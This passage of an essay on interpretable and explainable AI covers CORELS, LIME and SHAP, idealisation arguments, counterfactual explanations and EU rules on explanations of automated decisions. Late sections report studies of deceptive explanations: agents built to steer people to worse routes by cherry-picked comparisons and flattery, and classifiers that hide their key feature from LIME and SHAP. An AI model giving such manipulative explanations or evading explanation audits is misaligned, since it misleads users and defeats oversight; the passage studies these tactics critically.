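For everyone else, it predicts no arrest. On the Broward County data, its rates of correct and mistaken predictions are similar to those of COMPAS. CORELS finds the list that minimises

share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth including only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS uses mathematical results to rule out most of them. It found the best list in under a minute.

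COMPAS is an odd example of a complicated model that a simple one can replace, because experts designed it by hand, and Rudin says its documentation suggests people could interpret it if its owner published it. The comparison therefore shows that a secret model was no more accurate than a public one. Rudin's work on New York City's electrical grid is more relevant. When the team predicted failures from a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent. Being able to interpret the results helped much more, because it let the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose.

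Rudin claims that complex models often have no real advantage over simpler ones when the data consist of meaningful, named features. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* objects that algorithms people can read can't adequately model many real problems. It also cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best results on average, even if it is opaque. Rudin's proposed law would allow that, because it would ban a black box only where an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would make companies report how accurate the interpretable alternatives were.

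This proposal is hard to apply to many agents. MuZero's latent states have no named features that rules could refer to, and even the decision tree that replaced a Pong network had 769 nodes.

Readable models can need explaining too. *No silver bullet* points out that the explanations people find by inspecting such a model may contain redundant conditions. For example, someone reading down the CORELS list for a 30-year-old man with five prior offences would find that he is too old for the first two rules and fits the third, and might conclude that his age and his record both led to the prediction. But anyone with more than three prior offences gets the same prediction, so his age is irrelevant. For decision trees and lists, a program can quickly find explanations without redundant conditions. Redundant explanations are still true, so this is a much smaller problem than the one Rudin identified.

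### Learning from an ideal gas

Philosophers have debated whether a model that is wrong in places can still provide understanding. Boris Babic and colleagues (2021) compared explanations made after the event to fool's gold. They argued that such explanations give reasons that may have nothing to do with the prediction, and leave people with a false impression of understanding it. The philosopher Will Fleisher (2022) calls this the rationalisation objection and sets it out in three premises:

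- The explanation model computes a different function from the black box.
- Its outputs don't always match those of the black box.
- A model with both of these faults probably doesn't provide a significant degree of understanding.

Fleisher accepts the first two premises but rejects the third, because scientists learn a great deal from models with the same faults. The ideal gas law is

PV = nRT

where P is a gas's pressure, V its volume, n the amount of gas, T its temperature and R a constant. The law treats molecules as taking up almost no space and having no effect on one another. Real molecules do affect one another, and physicists have more accurate equations that allow for it. Yet someone who learns the ideal gas law comes to understand something about why gases behave as they do. A deliberate falsehood of this kind is called an idealisation.

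Fleisher's main example from AI is LIME, a popular method for explaining single decisions. To explain why a bank's model refused a loan, LIME makes many altered copies of the application, with a different income or a smaller debt, and records how the bank's model decides each one. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the real application. LIME gives the features with the largest effects in the linear model as the explanation.

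Fleisher argues that LIME's distortions help in the same ways as distortions in scientific models. They make the model simple enough for a person to use. They also mark some features as unimportant by giving them no weight, much as the ideal gas law sets the forces between molecules to zero. Some idealisations leave out things that do matter, so that a particular pattern is easier to see. To explain why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours, biologists use a model in which bats benefit from returning favours. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, because including chance and sexual reproduction would make that benefit harder to see.

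Fleisher holds that people understand why something happened if they grasp information about its causes well enough to use it. LIME showed that a program for telling wolves from huskies relied on snow in the background. An engineer could use that information even if LIME's linear model described the rest of the program badly. Rudin similarly concedes that even a separate explanation model would have exposed a neural network's reliance on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which indicated the type of machine. An explanation that is too unreliable to justify a diagnosis can still help someone find a fault in a model.

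Fleisher is right that a partly false model can still explain, but the comparison with gases also shows what LIME lacks. Physicists know that the gas law works well at low pressure and high temperature, and why it fails elsewhere. LIME's model is supposed to work for applications similar to the applicant's own, but the applicant can't tell how similar they have to be. Physicists also know that the zero in the gas law is deliberately false, whereas an applicant who learns that their address had no weight will probably take that as a fact about the bank's model.

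Fleisher claims only that there is no objection in principle to such methods, and accepts that successful uses may currently be rare. One reason for doubt is that LIME and SHAP often give different results about which features mattered. SHAP uses game theory to divide responsibility for an output among the features.

### Sullivan's test for idealisations

In 2021, the Dutch health institute RIVM's model of nitrogen pollution treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 kilometres and nitrogen from farms as spreading much further. This simplification made the model easier to compute but put too much of the blame on farms, and the institute later dropped it. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, asks why this distortion is unacceptable when the one in the gas law is fine. Both are false, so falsehood can't be the reason. Sullivan proposes examining an explanation method in four stages.

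| Stage | What success requires |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The explanation has a purpose that suits the setting. |
| Idealisation practice | There is a justified way of deciding what to distort, and it fits the purpose. |
| Ideals and rules | The method passes an experimental test that reflects the aims of that practice. |
| Explanation for users | It fits the purpose, and users recognise its limits. |

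Sullivan's standard for the second stage is the practice that Fleisher attributes to LIME, distorting only what makes no difference to the result. The gas law meets this standard where it applies. Physicists can add the effects of molecules on one another term by term and see that each new term changes the answer less than the last. According to Sullivan, Fleisher showed that methods like LIME are meant to meet this standard, but not that they do.

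To find out whether they do, Sullivan suggests three possible rules. In the "map" rule, the explanation model e has to give the same output as the black box b for every input x:

e(x) = b(x)

The "elimination" rule applies to one decision at a time. If the explanation treats some features as irrelevant, removing any of them from the input must not change the black box's decision. A third rule relaxes either of the first two, so that it only has to hold with some minimum probability.

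Suppose an engineer says that the delivery robot took the ramp on one trip from the mail room because it was loaded. The rule about loads gives the right output for this trip, but it treats the robot's starting point as irrelevant. The loaded robot takes the lift when it starts from its charger, so the explanation fails the elimination rule, which tests whether the decision stays the same when everything except the stated reason changes. FAX, the system that tested claims about Crafter agents, could instead change the stated reason to see whether the decision changed.

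Sullivan concludes that the leading methods probably distort more than they should. In a 2019 comparison, the best explanation method approached only 85 per cent agreement with the black box, and LIME often did worse, so these methods fail the map rule. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues built classifiers whose most important feature could be kept out of LIME and SHAP explanations. The classifiers handled real inputs differently from the altered copies that these methods rely on.

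The map rule seems too strict. The ideal gas law would fail it, because the law gives wrong answers at high pressure. A surrogate that passed would make the black box unnecessary, as Rudin says, so the rule can't identify a useful idealisation of a black box that people still need.

Elimination is closer to what a listener wants to know, but Sullivan knew of no experiment that had tested it directly. The evidence that LIME and SHAP fail this rule comes largely from deliberate attacks, which show that the methods can fail but not how often they fail in ordinary use. Some features also can't simply be removed. A route planner can't run without a starting point, so the engineer has to substitute another one, and the result may depend on which one they choose. Like FAX, the rule covers only inputs, so it would miss the lift's breakdown rate.

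### A true counterfactual for the wrong purpose

Another common way to explain a refusal is to describe a small change that would have reversed it, such as "you would have got the loan if you had owed $1,000 less". Supporters say such an explanation can't be false, because it comes from running the black box itself. Sullivan replies that it still involves idealisation, because many changes would have reversed the decision and the method has to select a few.

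Which factors an explanation should include depends on its purpose. An applicant who wants a loan next year needs to know what they can change, but one who wants to know why the bank refused needs to know which factor made the most difference. That factor could be something they can't change, such as their sex, and a list of practical steps would then omit it, even if every item on the list were true.

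The two purposes also require different facts. To explain the refusal, a method can change income while keeping everything else fixed, because it only has to describe the bank's model. To give useful advice, it has to account for what would happen in the world if the applicant tried to raise their income. An applicant may be able to earn more only by changing jobs, and the bank's model may count a short time in a job against them. Sullivan cites a survey which found that most methods for giving such advice don't model these connections. Researchers also tend to test the advice by asking whether people understand the bank's model, when they should be asking whether people could follow the advice.

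Sullivan suggests that several flawed methods might work better together than any one alone, as chemists use incompatible models of the same molecule for different purposes. An attack that Slack and colleagues designed for LIME didn't work on SHAP, although one designed for SHAP did affect LIME. But somebody would have to decide what to conclude when the methods disagree, and several conflicting explanations may only confuse an applicant. Sullivan thinks this approach may be useful mainly to engineers who audit models.

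The same false model can be a good explanation for one person and a bad one for another. The model in which the lift always takes 6 minutes can justify the ramp to a visitor, but it would mislead someone waiting for an urgent parcel. An engineer who knows the time varies can say "6 minutes on average", which at least warns people that some rides take longer. But with LIME, often neither the bank nor the applicant knows where the linear model is inaccurate, so the bank can't give a similar warning.

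### Good practice can mislead people

Disclosing a distortion helps only if people notice the disclosure, and explanations that seem helpful easily persuade them. *Deceptive AI Explanations* (2020) showed in an experiment with 200 participants that altered explanations of a text classifier could fool people. Programs with some knowledge of the subject detected the alterations more than 80 per cent of the time.

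In *Rethinking Explainable AI*, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) used advice about what people like in an explanation, mostly from Miller's work, to promote bad routes. They didn't need to forge anything. They imagined a shopkeeper who pays for drivers to pass the shop. Fifty people looked at maps showing several routes and their travel times, and chose one. An AI agent then recommended a route, typically a longer one, and the participants chose again.

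The agents argued for their routes in different ways. The "exhaustive" agent wrote at length about topics such as traffic lights and topography. Everything it wrote was true, but it never gave a reason for its route. The "contrastive" agent compared its route only with slower ones. The "statistical" agent discussed formulas for travel time, and the "sociable" agent complimented people on their taste.

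| Agent | How often people changed their choice | Share who would install it in their car |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | over 43% | 40% |
| Contrastive | over 43% | 38% |
| Statistical | 15% | 6% |
| Sociable | 18% | 4% |

The other 12 per cent of participants wanted no agent. Of the 50 people, 44 changed their choice at least once. Masters and colleagues also tested an agent that recommended a bad route without explaining why, and showed the routes in a table ranked by speed. It changed people's choices 10.7 per cent of the time. Because this agent differed from the others in several ways, the study can't show how much of the other agents' influence came from the explanations alone. The participants also knew nothing about traffic or road conditions and might reasonably have assumed that the agent did, so they weren't necessarily foolish to change their choices.

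The contrastive agent's success doesn't mean that contrastive explanations are misleading in general. The agent chose its own foil and could always find a slower route to compare with its own, whereas a visitor who asks the delivery robot "why not the lift?" chooses the foil. Masters and colleagues recommend that designers help people make their own comparisons, which would prevent an agent from choosing only those that favour it. They also recommend making the full data behind a decision available on request.

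Somebody designed those agents to mislead, but an honest designer can also mislead by accident. *When Explanations Deceive* (Tekkesinoglu, 2026) distinguishes unintentional deception, which comes from a method's limits or from human biases, from intentional deception through fabrication, concealment or manipulation. Between them is a grey area in which people know about a method's limits and ignore or exploit them. For example, a bank might try several explanation methods on a refused loan and send the applicant an explanation that doesn't mention their neighbourhood. The bank needn't alter any of the explanations, and an auditor would find it hard to tell this from an honest choice of method.

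Some writers would use "deception" even more broadly. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* notes that one could call any explanation reconstructed after the event a lie, because the agent never used the model that the explanation describes. The book reserves the word for statements the agent knows to be false. That seems sensible, since an engineer who openly presents a surrogate as a rough summary isn't lying.

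### What European law requires

Rudin complained in 2018 that European data protection law seemed to give people a right to an explanation without making clear whether the explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered part of this question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025).

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, whom the Court calls CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain facts about her equal weight. The information she received also indicated that her credit standing was very good, although the assessment had led the phone company to refuse her.

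The Court held that the General Data Protection Regulation gives people in CK's position a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. It reasoned that they can't effectively challenge a decision without understanding what led to it. The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

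The Court therefore requires companies to give a simplified explanation of the procedure they actually used. A justification that sounds reasonable but played no part in the decision wouldn't meet this standard. A surrogate's rule probably wouldn't either, unless the company could show that the real system works in the same way. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. A counterfactual obtained by running the real system would do this, though Sullivan's warning still applies if the company mentions only the changes that suit it.

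CK also had no way to check what Dun & Bradstreet told her. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the company to disclose its formula and other scores it had calculated in the six months before and after hers. The Court ruled that a company that claims its information is a trade secret must show it to a regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. Someone outside the company can therefore compare the short explanation with the real procedure.

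The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. Article 86, which Prighter reproduces in *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, applies when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision that seriously affects someone. If that person thinks the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the decision's main elements. Because the explanation only has to cover the decision's main elements, it can clearly be simplified. But Article 86 has no wording like "actually applied", so it is less explicit than the Court about faithfulness. Neither rule forces a company to replace a black box with an interpretable model, whereas Rudin's proposed law would.

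It is also uncertain when people can start using Article 86. According to the AI Act's *Article 86*, it was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, an amending law postponed the main obligations for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is in the ninth chapter, and *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which lists the changes, doesn't mention it, so its date may not have moved. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules defining those systems are in the postponed part. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that high-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness. For now, someone refused credit by an automated system, as CK was, has a firmer claim under data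 protection law.
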